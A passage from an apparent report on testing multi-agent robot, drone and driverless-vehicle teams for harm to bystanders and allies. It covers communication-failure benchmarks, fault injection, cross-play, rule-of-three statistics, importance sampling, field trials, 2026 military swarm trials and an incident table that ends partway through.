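Radio links fail more often than they are attacked. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested four simple agents on a simulated grid, using coded rules rather than learned policies. In one task, a coordinator sent each agent its next destination.

| Condition | Destinations reached |
|---|---|
| Perfect link | 96.7% |
| Messages arrive half a second late | 65.8% |
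| 80% of messages lost | 10.0% |
| 80% lost, each message sent twice | 21.9% |
| Information up to 20 steps old | 2.5% |
| No messages at all | 3.6% |

If each copy of a message is lost independently with probability p, sending it twice lowers the chance that neither copy arrives from p to p². At 80% loss, that chance is still 0.8² = 64%, which is why sending messages twice helps but doesn't restore the team's performance.

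In a second task, the agents combine their views to detect objects. Losing messages made no difference, because each agent could already detect the objects in its own area. But old or conflicting messages added objects to the combined picture that were not there, and the accuracy score fell from 95.8 to 14.0. A tester who only blocked messages would have concluded that the team does not depend on them.

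A learned team can tolerate long gaps in communication if each agent can also act on its own observations. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four agents with a learned policy still reached their goals without collisions when they received no messages for 75% of an episode, but performance degraded at 95%. This doesn't show that learned policies handle lost messages better than coded ones, since Bansal and Gangwani's agents could learn their destinations only from messages. It also doesn't show how the learned team would respond to incorrect messages.

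### When one member fails

A fault test makes one team member stop, act at random or act in the most damaging way available. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* that learned teams are vulnerable to such faults because each agent adapts during training to partners that always follow their policies. When one agent malfunctions, the others are still adapted to its normal behavior, and coordination can break down.

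Where a team member fails can matter as much as the failure itself. Suppose a robot carrying a 1.2 m shelf breaks down in the 3 m corridor. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 0.9 m on each side, which is enough for a person but not for a second shelf. If it stops against a wall, it leaves 1.8 m on the other side, and the working robots can keep going. Each one that passes reduces the gap to 0.6 m, so a steady stream of deliveries traps the worker. The team would score better in the second case even though the worker would be worse off.

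Most fault tests focus on whether the team recovers. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) describes a simulated swarm with hand-written rules, in which drones claim places in a picture and the claims of destroyed drones expire. The swarm formed the picture in 95% of 240 runs under the hardest conditions, and repaired it after half the drones failed without warning. Zhou and colleagues' learned policy also recovered. When they removed some drones, the others spread out to fill the empty places.

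Regrouping after losses helps the mission, but it sends drones through space that may have been clear a moment earlier. In *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026), the loss of ten drones split a swarm running a learned policy into three groups. An early version of the policy took 130 steps to reunite them, and a later version took 55, mainly by cutting unnecessary movement. A shorter recovery probably exposes bystanders for less time, but the number of steps does not show whether the drones flew over anyone.

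A physical test with hand-written rules raises a similar concern. In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (2025), three robots dug pellets out of a tunnel that also contained a fourth robot, switched off. The working robots did not know it was faulty. Using a rule for responding to contact, they manoeuvred around it and nudged it into a less obstructive position. This works well for a disabled robot, but robots with such limited sensing might also push an injured person, so a tester should repeat the trial with a dummy in the tunnel.

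### Partners the team never trained with

Developers often train agents by *self-play*, in which each agent learns alongside copies of itself. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that such agents settle on arbitrary conventions and may fail with a partner that learned different ones. For example, robots that meet head-on in a corridor can pass each other if both have learned to keep left or both have learned to keep right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they move towards the same wall.

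*Cross-play* tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. If J(i, j) is the score when an agent from run i works with one from run j, then for n runs

self-play score = (1/n) Σ J(i, i),

cross-play score = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ J(i, j) over all i ≠ j.

Suppose two of four runs produce robots that keep left and two produce robots that keep right. Robots from every run succeed 100% of the time with their own copies, so the developer's ordinary tests would not reveal a problem. But only two of the six possible pairs of different runs keep to the same side, so the cross-play score is 33%.

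The runs usually differ only in their random seed, but real partners differ in more than that. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compared agents from different seeds with agents from separately written implementations of the same algorithm, and found no meaningful gap. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) warns that agents trained by the same algorithm may share hidden assumptions about their partners, and also pairs its agents with 40 partners trained by four other methods. This warning is compatible with the first result, because separately written implementations still use the same algorithm. An ally's drones may well come from a different supplier and be trained with a different algorithm, so testing with partners trained by other methods is more relevant. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes the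 further step of pairing agents with real people or with models that imitate them.

*Ad hoc teamwork* is the wider problem of working with unknown teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to 2005 and its formal definition to 2010. The agent may adapt to its teammates, whereas the strictest cross-play tests require it to succeed the first time it meets them.

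Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, tested this with three simulated drones chasing two faster ones. For each run, they drew two teammates at random from four that the learned policy had never encountered. Two of the four followed hand-written rules, and the other two combined learning with a hand-written rule.

Two methods that train a fixed team succeeded in no more than 40% of runs. The proposed method, which trains with a growing variety of partners, succeeded in 82%, but 13.67% of its runs still had collisions. When the obstacles were also in new places, its success rate fell to 44% and its collision rate rose to 54.67%. Across all seven methods, collision rates on the new layouts ranged from 54.67% to 70%. Each method's success and collision rates add up to between 95% and 99%, which suggests that most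 failures were collisions rather than slow chases.

Training with varied partners therefore helped a lot with new partners, but gave almost no advantage when the surroundings changed too. The next-best method succeeded in 42.67% of the runs with both changes and had the same collision rate. Anyone who approved the policy based on separate tests of new partners and new places would have missed this. The figures also depend on the layouts. In another set of trials, where drones joined and left during the chase, the best method collided in only about 14% of runs on new layouts. Li, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes accept a higher risk of collision to finish the chase sooner.

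### Why this is the closest laboratory test for allied forces

An allied unit shares the team's space, moves with a purpose and has its own habits, but it did not train with the team. A partner in a cross-play test has all of these features, while a scripted pedestrian has few of them. The test also needs no attacker or broken part, because the two sides can collide even when both do exactly what they learned to do.

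*Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the military case because its tests pair groups instead of individuals. In a cooking game for two, three or five players, one trained team works with a group of unfamiliar collaborators. Teams trained for this situation were better than self-play teams at coordinating with their own members and the other group at the same time.

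But in all these experiments the partners share one task, so harming the partner usually lowers the team's own score. An ally may have a different task, such as evacuating casualties while the team searches for vehicles. To make cross-play a test for harm to allies, the tester should give the partner its own task and measure how well the partner does with and without the team. If the ally evacuates ten people alone and seven when the team is present, the team has prevented three evacuations, whatever its own score.

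The tester should repeat this with teams from several training runs. Cross-play shows that retraining can change a team's conventions even when the reward and code stay the same, so a successful joint exercise with last year's policy is weak evidence that this year's will succeed.

### Do worst-case tests exaggerate the risk?

Critics of worst-case testing reasonably object that a hostile search can combine a precisely wrong reading with the worst possible moment, which may almost never happen in service. Developers who respond to every such failure can also make a team worse. Mguni and colleagues note that agents trained against a constant worst-case opponent often become too cautious to do their work well. The evidence also partly supports the critics, because Li, Mao and colleagues found that teams that performed well in ordinary conditions also tended to cope well with mild disturbances.

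The same study supports the reply, because ordinary performance became a poorer predictor of how a team would cope as disturbances grew more severe. Ordinary trials can also miss a dependence completely. In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation task, agents that sent each message once and agents that sent it twice both scored 96.7% with a perfect link. More trials with a perfect link would not have shown which was safer, but at 80% message loss one did more than twice as well as the other. A dependence found with a hostile input may also matter without an attacker, since sensors make mistakes on their own. Yao and colleagues advise developers to allow for sensor noise when they tune a swarm.

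Mguni and colleagues offer a compromise for training that testers could adapt. A program chooses when a member fails and which one, but loses c points for every fault, so a fault benefits it only if the team loses more than c points. Suppose a breakdown loses the team 0.5 points in an open aisle and 8 at a junction. With no penalty, the program causes both breakdowns, but with a penalty of 2 it causes only the one at the junction. In a simulated road network, the program concentrated its faults at intersections and at entry and exit points. Training against faults selected this way improved final performance by up to 21.4% in a pursuit game and up to 116.7% in a combat game.

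To find the worst harm to outsiders, the program would have to maximise that harm instead of lost reward, because the failure that loses the team the most reward may not be the most dangerous one for a bystander. The penalty also treats every fault as equally likely. Adaptive stress testing handles this better because it searches for the most likely route to a failure.

Worst-case tests are good evidence that a policy has a harmful dependence, but they don't reliably show how often it will cause harm. After finding one, testers can reduce the disturbance until the harm disappears, then compare that level with the errors of real sensors and radios. If the harm still occurs at everyday levels of error, the test can't be dismissed as unrealistic.

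## How many harmless trials are enough?

To estimate how often a team will harm someone, testers have to run it in the conditions they expect in service and count the runs that cause harm. A count of zero doesn't rule out harm in later runs, because a team that harms someone once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without harming anyone.

### The rule of three

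Suppose each run harms someone with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a team harms no one in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harm is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. Showing that a team harms someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run is one shift, a warehouse with three shifts a day would need about 27 years to complete them.

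*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30. Smaller samples need the exact formula. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports six outdoor swarm flights in which eight drones with a run-time guard avoided every collision. The exact 95% upper bound on the collision rate per flight is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. If 39% of such flights ended in a collision, six flights in a row would still pass without one about one time in 20.

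A higher confidence level or a single accident raises the number of runs needed. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so supporting the same claim requires 46,000 clean runs. If one run causes harm, the 95% bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the tester needs 47,000 runs in total, with no further harm.

Another question in the medical guide is how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If a test oracle misses half of all harmful runs, a clean record limits only the rate of harm the oracle can detect, and the bound on the rate of all harm doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

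Developers may object that they know more about their system than the number of clean runs. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible harm rate before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information this way, partly because priors meant to be neutral can give different results. After 30,000 clean runs, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of 1 in 10,000. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.64 in 10,000.

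*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, makes a similar case for vehicles. Nobody builds an autonomous vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before testing, so the useful question is how much confidence the test miles add. According to the post, the simpler calculation, which assumes that nothing changes and all the evidence is relevant, is still useful because a claim that fails even under those ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic. If a learned team's training included no bystanders, there may be little prior evidence about whether the team would harm them.

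### What counts as one trial?

Six flights with eight drones make 48 individual drone flights, and 48 clean trials would lower the bound to about 6%. But the eight drones in a flight share the same wind, the same software and often the same network. If their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n agents carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, eight agents count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8. Even 100 agents would count as slightly less than two, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. The six flights then provide about 11 independent drone flights instead of 48, and the bound on harm per drone flight is about 24%.

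The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when no harm has occurred. The number of trials a run counts for also depends on how the agents fail together. In the earlier model, where agents act as one with probability ρ and otherwise err independently, eight agents with ρ = 0.5 would count as about 4.5 trials in a clean run. A record without harm can't show which model is right or what ρ is. Near misses may give some indication, but it is safer to count each run as one trial, however many agents take part. A run is also the natural unit for a joint side effect.

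Separate runs can also be correlated. Suppose a tester simulates 300 shifts in each of 100 warehouse layouts. If harm depends partly on the layout, so that shifts in the same layout have a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 shifts are equivalent to only about 970 independent shifts, and the bound is about 1 in 320. The same number of runs spread over 1,000 layouts, with 30 shifts in each, is equivalent to about 7,700 independent shifts and gives a bound of about 1 in 2,600. Adding layouts is therefore better than repeating shifts in the same ones.

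### A result for eight agents is not a result for 100

A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of eight has 28 pairs and a team of 100 has 4,950. Suppose harm needs two agents, and every pair has the same small, independent chance of causing it. If tests with eight agents show a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 per run, the rate with 100 agents could still be about 1 in 57, which is 177 times that limit.

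Harm that needs three agents would grow faster, because the number of possible trios rises from 56 to 161,700. The same tests could then not rule out a harm rate of about 25% in the larger team. Harm that needs nine agents cannot occur in runs with eight, however many are done.

These calculations can be too pessimistic when a larger team works in a proportionally larger area, because most pairs never meet and the number of close encounters may grow only linearly with the number of agents. But density often rises with team size, which is how Yao and colleagues explain why their larger swarms were more fragile.

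A limit that has no effect in a small team can also matter in a large one. Phillips and colleagues calculated that their drones' onboard computers could check for collisions among up to 3,968 drones. They expect the radio network to become overloaded well before that, so safe flights with eight drones would not show how large a team can get before messages begin to fail. Testers should collect harmless trials at every team size they want to approve, or explain why results at one size apply to another.

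### Retraining restarts the count

Harmless trials are evidence about the policy that was tested. After retraining, the same robots may follow different conventions, as the cross-play experiments showed, so the earlier trials don't bound the new policy's harm rate.

Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a policy and tests each one in 3,000 runs without harm. Together, the 30,000 runs bound the average rate of harm across the ten versions at 1 in 10,000, but the latest version's own runs bound its rate only at 1 in 1,000. If the first nine versions were safe and the tenth harmed someone in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no harm in any of the 30,000 runs.

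Repeating 30,000 runs after every small update may be impractical outside a simulator. A developer can include test results from earlier versions in a Bayesian prior, but must then justify how similar the new policy is assumed to be. Rerunning the old test cases helps check this assumption, although two policies that agree on those cases may differ on others.

### Importance sampling

Testers can reduce the number of simulated runs by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting for the change. This method is called *importance sampling*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use it to estimate crash rates. If P(x) is the real probability of a set of conditions x and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

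harm rate ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) O(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x)/q(x),

where O(xᵢ) is 1 if run i causes harm and 0 otherwise. A condition that appears 500 times too often in the test gets a weight of 1/500, so on average the estimate is correct.

Suppose a dangerous condition, such as a worker entering the corridor just as two large shelves approach, occurs in 1 of 1,000 shifts and leads to harm 2% of the time. The true harm rate from this condition is 2 in 100,000 shifts (0.001 × 0.02). The tester simulates 1,000 shifts and includes the condition in half of them.

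| | With the condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Real probability | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Probability in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Simulated shifts | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful shifts | About 10 | 0 |

The estimate is 10 × 0.002 / 1,000, which is 2 in 100,000. Plain random sampling would need about 500,000 shifts to produce ten harmful ones. Because ten is still a small number, the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.0 to 3.7 in 100,000.

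### When the weights mislead

The weights depend on real probabilities that a simulator can't supply. If the worker enters at that moment in 1 of 100 shifts rather than the assumed 1 in 1,000, the true harm rate is ten times the estimate. Extra runs would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error. Testers have to get the probability from records of real shifts, and the final interval should include the uncertainty in those records.

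*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring the size of the set of dangerous scenarios, regardless of how likely each one is. This removes the need for large amounts of driving data, but the result isn't a harm rate. A vehicle with many dangerous scenarios that almost never happen could score worse than one with a few that happen every day.

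Harm from a condition the tester did not expect is harder to measure. In the example, all 500 shifts without the dangerous condition were harmless, but the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the harm rate in ordinary shifts, which is 300 times the estimated total harm rate. If one of those shifts had caused harm, its weight of 1.998 would have raised the estimate from 2 in 100,000 to about 2 in 1,000. Importance sampling therefore measures dangers the tester already knows about efficiently, but supporting a claim that the team's total harm rate is below 1 in 10,000 would still take tens of thousands of harmless ordinary shifts.

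When a test changes the probabilities at every step, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If the runs are long, a few of them can end up with most of the total weight. The effective number of harmful runs is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each harmful run. For example, if one harmful run has a weight of 1 and nine have a weight of 0.01, the effective number is about 1.2. Testers should report this number along with the estimate.

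The simulated people must also behave realistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how existing crash simulations represent road users' behavior and how often different situations occur. It uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated traffic. Warehouses and drone operators may have few such records, especially of harm to outsiders that involved no collision.

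### A driving test that speeds up crashes

Liu and colleagues apply importance sampling to traffic by changing the behaviour of one other vehicle at a time. At each step, their software multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It adds up these products for each vehicle, picks the vehicle with the highest total, and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. The rest of the traffic behaves normally.

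The software estimates the chance of a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. This works well if the car has trouble in the same situations as people. But a learned policy may fail in a situation that a person would find easy, and the test would not make that situation more common. Changing one vehicle at a time may also be an inefficient way to find harm that occurs only when several vehicles behave unusually at once.

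In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town, which took 936 hours of computing time. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate, but the researchers had adjusted the drivers' errors to match crash statistics.

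Plain sampling would also have been feasible for a system this unsafe, because 33,000 simulated miles would produce about 100 crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce as many, so importance sampling should help most with safer systems. The estimate also leaves out some kinds of failure, such as crashes caused by not detecting another vehicle, because Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact positions of all the other vehicles.

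The laps revealed faults as well as a crash rate. Once, when another vehicle edged into a roundabout, the car stopped and stayed there. The developers fixed this problem after the researchers reported it. Another time, the car stopped at a green light and blocked the traffic behind it. Such stops harm other drivers, but they don't affect the crash rate unless someone hits the car.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

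Liu and colleagues also ran the software through a separate set of tests chosen to vary in difficulty. The car hit a pedestrian in 79% of the tests where one crossed outside a crosswalk. That is strong evidence of a fault, but not an estimate of how often the car would hit a pedestrian in ordinary traffic, because the researchers left out the easiest cases and sampled difficult ones more densely.

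Finding rare failures and estimating their rate call for different methods. The adaptive stress testing of Lee and colleagues is good at finding rare failures, but its runs have no weights for converting the results into a rate. Once a search has found a failure, the tester can identify the conditions that led to it, find out how often those conditions occur in service, and use importance sampling to estimate the harm they cause.

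The order matters because developers usually fix the failures a search finds, which produces a new policy. They should therefore stop changing the policy before the tester starts the runs that will estimate its harm rate. Those runs should use new test cases, because a policy's success on cases already used to improve it is weak evidence of how it will handle others.

### What driverless fleets can show

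Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of how much exposure a safety claim needs. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the maximum rate, here 1.09 per 100 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

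In 2016, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously, according to Fortune (2016). By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At one point, it was adding more than 4 million miles a week. Waymo still considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

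More frequent harms take less driving to measure. Over the same 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected, which works out to about 3 instead of 58. The 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the rate is uncertain by a factor of 14 even though it is clearly below the human rate. Measuring how safe a fleet is takes much more evidence than showing that it is safer than a benchmark.

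The results for individual cities show how little a clean record can mean. In three of them, Waymo's cars had no crashes with a serious injury or death, and the rule of three gives these upper bounds:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

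The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there, and the Austin record only just supports the same conclusion. In Atlanta, the cars drove 8.6 million miles without such a crash, but cars no safer than human drivers could have done the same. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over that distance, and none about 15% of the time.

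All these figures combine several versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power, and it evaluates each new version separately before release. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole service so far, but it can't show that the newest version is as safe as the average.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This supports the company's conclusion that its cars crash less often, but how much less often depends on which crashes and miles the analysis includes.

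Crash rates also omit some harm to outsiders. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. This makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, but it excludes crashes such as when a cyclist swerves to avoid a driverless car and hits someone else. It also excludes the delay when several driverless cars stop in the same street and block an ambulance.

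## What have field trials and real deployments shown?

The accuracy of a failure rate from a simulator depends on how well the simulator models the wind, the radio links and the people nearby. Testers need field trials to measure the *simulation-to-reality gap*, which is the difference between how a team behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world. Few published swarm studies include outdoor flights, as Phillips and colleagues point out, so most of the public evidence comes from military announcements and accident reports.

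Little evidence from field trials and deployments concerns teams that learned to coordinate. The organisers of three prominent swarm trials in 2026 published no measure of harm to outsiders. Groups of drones, boats and cars have harmed bystanders and allied forces. Investigators and operators have mostly blamed wind, set-up mistakes, misidentified aircraft and overloaded support staff, and none has blamed learned coordination.

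### How a trial can protect people while testing for harm

A trial can often measure a danger without exposing anyone to it. To test the corridor robots, staff can close the corridor, run the robots with real shelves and record the free width. If the width falls below 0.8 m, the robots would have trapped a person. To test whether the robots detect people, staff can add a dummy with the size, warmth and movement that the sensors respond to, although it won't panic or try to squeeze past as a person might.

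Volunteers in a trial react, but under EASA's definition they are no longer bystanders. They know about the test, and people who don't may behave differently.

Testers can replace an armed drone's explosive with an inert payload of the same weight and shape, so that the drone flies as it would with the real one. They then record where each drone would have exploded and which stand-ins for bystanders and allied forces were within range of the blast.

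An *exclusion zone* keeps people out of the area that a failing drone could reach. At a 2023 drone show in Melbourne, its size depended on the drones' height and top speed, according to the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), a report by Australia's transport safety investigator. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at height h while moving at speed v lands at a distance of

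v√(2h/g),

where g is 9.8 m/s². At 100 m and 10 m/s, that is 45 m. A drone whose motors keep running can go much further. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to notice and switch it off, it covers another 150 m before it starts to fall.

Safety operators can stop a trial before anyone gets hurt, but they also affect the result. If an operator stops a robot just before it reaches a dummy, the run is harmless only because of the operator. Testers should count these interventions and simulate what the robot team would have done without them.

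Trials can also endanger bystanders. After an autonomous vessel in test mode struck a rowing boat, US Coast Guard investigators advised owners to review operators' training and consider requiring a minimum number of observers. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reports that the investigators consider proper crewing and training especially important when a test reduces the vessel's safety features.

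### Mixing real and virtual vehicles

Flying hundreds of real drones is expensive and risky, so testers can fly a few and simulate the rest:

1. The real drones fly over an empty range and transmit their positions.
2. A simulator adds virtual drones and people, and sends the real drones the messages or sensor readings that these would produce.
3. The real drones react, and the simulator updates the virtual drones and people in response.
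4. A test oracle records any harm to the virtual people.

The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a plan to mix real and virtual drones in 2027 to match the size of swarm a real battle might involve.

Flying real drones alongside simulated people and drones exposes the real drones to real wind without putting a person underneath them. But if the simulator gives a drone a virtual person's position, the test doesn't show whether the drone's camera would have detected a real person. Virtual drones also create no turbulence, and they don't crowd the radio channel unless the testers add that traffic.

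Delays between the range and the simulator can also distort the results. If two drones approach each other at a combined speed of 10 m/s and the position data are 0.2 seconds old, the recorded distance between them is off by 2 m. Testers should measure this delay and ignore any near miss that it could explain.

### What only the field reveals

The Melbourne show illustrates how much a rehearsal can miss. The night before, the pilot found that the wind was well above the drones' limit of 15.6 knots and reduced a planned test to ten drones hovering at 10 m, which passed. The next evening, the crew measured 12 to 14 knots at ground level and launched all 500 drones without taking a reading at the height of the show. The wind in the show area was more than twice the limit.

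Within about 45 seconds of take-off, 123 drones had registered as out of position, but the swarm still moved towards the show area as programmed. The pilot's first command to hold position failed because the pilot had not selected any drones. A second command reached the drones that were still connected, but the control computer soon lost contact with almost 400 of them in 20 seconds. 427 drones fell into the harbour.

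These drones followed preset waypoints and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so the accident is not evidence about learned policies. But a learned team would face the same wind, and a hover test with a few of its drones would predict the full team's behavior at higher altitude just as poorly.

The control computer displayed the wind speed at the drones, but the pilot did not know about this display and the software had no alert for excessive wind, so the wind alone doesn't explain the outcome. The ATSB also found that a high workload had affected the pilot's decisions. Clients, managers and support staff had repeatedly interrupted the preparations. The operator has since required two approved pilots at every show, test flights to measure the wind in the show area, and several points during the launch at which the crew decides whether to continue.

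Testing the drones alone would not have shown how the pilot contributed to this. According to Kohler's *TPS, NATO partner to guide human-drone swarm interaction*, the US Air Force Test Pilot School now tests the operator and the swarm as one unit, with repeated rounds of modelling and simulation. The operator gives the swarm a goal, and the software determines how to pursue it. The same order can produce different behaviour each time, so one successful rehearsal is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

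Field trials also show how accurately drones can measure their own positions. Ordinary satellite positioning was not accurate enough for the Melbourne drones, which were 36 cm wide and flew as little as 1.5 m apart. Suppose two such drones are meant to be 1.5 m apart, centre to centre, and collide if that distance falls below 0.36 m. Suppose also that their position errors along the line between them are independent and normally distributed.

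| Typical error of each drone (standard deviation) | Typical error in the distance between them | Chance of overlap at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.14 m | Practically zero |
| 0.5 m | 0.71 m | About 5% |

A simulator that assumes errors of 0.1 m would therefore miss a danger that is common when the real errors are 0.5 m.

If all the drones have the same navigation error, they keep their spacing and don't collide, but the whole formation drifts off course. This is worse for bystanders, because the team's spacing measurements look normal even when the formation is drifting towards people. A field trial should therefore measure positions with equipment that doesn't depend on the drones' navigation.

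Radio links can also fail together. In Melbourne, almost 400 of 500 links failed within 20 seconds. A simulator in which each link fails independently would be very unlikely to produce this.

### What a field trial cannot ethically test

No responsible tester would trap an unsuspecting worker during a fire, fly armed drones over allied troops or block a real ambulance, so testers have to study the parts of such events separately. For example, they could run the robots past dummies, observe people in an evacuation drill without robots, and then combine the results in a simulator. The drill would not show how people react when a robot blocks their way, so testers would still have to assume the reaction that matters most.

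### Three military trials in 2026

Public accounts of three trials are detailed enough to show what the organisers tested. The last column suggests measures of harm that would have suited each trial.

| Trial | What the organisers tested | A useful measure of harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Army Warfighting Experiment, England | Data sharing between three countries, target recognition, operators' effectiveness | How often the system marks allies or civilians as targets |
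| CURTAIN CALL, California | Tracking of one or several attackers, response speed, communication links | How often the system launches against friendly aircraft, and where debris lands |
| Swarm Forge demonstration, Florida | Near-simultaneous strikes on inflatable tanks | Distance from each armed drone to the nearest stand-in |

None of the announcements includes such a measure. The organisers may have recorded harm or near misses without publishing them, so outsiders can't assume there were none.

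British, Australian and US troops spent three weeks on Salisbury Plain during the Army Warfighting Experiment. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes operators launching up to six drones at a time, using what one operator called "pretty simple AI software". In near-continuous rain, the drones divided an area among themselves, scanned it and sent back images. The teams also retrained their recognition models on site.

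The three countries agreed on rules for what a swarm may do, and pooled training images to help the software tell friendly forces from enemy ones. Both steps could reduce harm to allies, but the British Army gives no error rate for recognising allied forces. The countries took turns flying the missions, so the trial tested whether their computers could exchange data, but not whether their swarms can safely share airspace. Testing this would require a cross-play test with two or more countries' drones in the air at once.

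CURTAIN CALL is a drone swarm that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) is developing to protect troops from other drones. Cameras and sensors detect a threat, a human operator approves the response, and a group of drones takes off to form a barrier. After a first demonstration, AFRICOM's chief of science, technology and innovation said the aim had been "to expose system realities early" (Weiler, 2026, *AFRICOM explores drone swarm technology to counter emerging threats*).

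A second test, from 27 April to 1 May, compared an attack by one drone with a coordinated attack by several. Weiler (2026) reports in *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* that the system tracked the attackers and responded faster than before. Defense Daily's *U.S. AFRICOM Experimenting With 'Zone Defense' Concept For Countering Drones* (2026) reports that the test included nine interceptors in a three-by-three formation. AFRICOM did not release the number of attackers stopped or the cost of each interception (DroneXL, 2026), so it is unclear how well the system performed even its main task.

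Swarm Forge is a US project for testing ways of fighting with and against AI. On 8 January, one operator at Camp Blanding launched four drones, some carrying plastic explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). A defence official did not say whether or how the drones used AI. The drones struck almost simultaneously, but the range was empty, so the demonstration is weak evidence about what they would do with allied vehicles beside the targets.

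### Incidents outside the laboratory

Nine incidents have enough public detail for at least a rough classification.

| Incident | Reported cause | Who or what was harmed | Learned policy? | Was coordination to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missiles, Iraq war, 2003 | Misidentified aircraft, too much trust in automation | Three allied aircrew killed | No, programmed logic | Partly, because air-defence systems shared too little information |
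| Drone show, Melbourne, 2023 | Wind above the limit | 427 drones lost | No, preset waypoints | Partly, because the drones could not avoid one another |
| Cars honking, San Francisco, 2024 | A safety feature reacting to other cars in the fleet | Residents lost sleep | None reported | Yes, through interaction between the cars |
| Drone show, Orlando, 2024 | Missing flight-path file, misaligned show (preliminary) | A child seriously injured | No, preset flight paths | Partly, because the drones collided |
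| Support boat capsized, California, 2025 | Software failures and human error | Captain thrown into the water | Not disclosed | Between software systems, not between boats |
| Drone boats collided, California, 2025 | Software failures and human error | Boats only, as far as reported | Not disclosed | Possibly |
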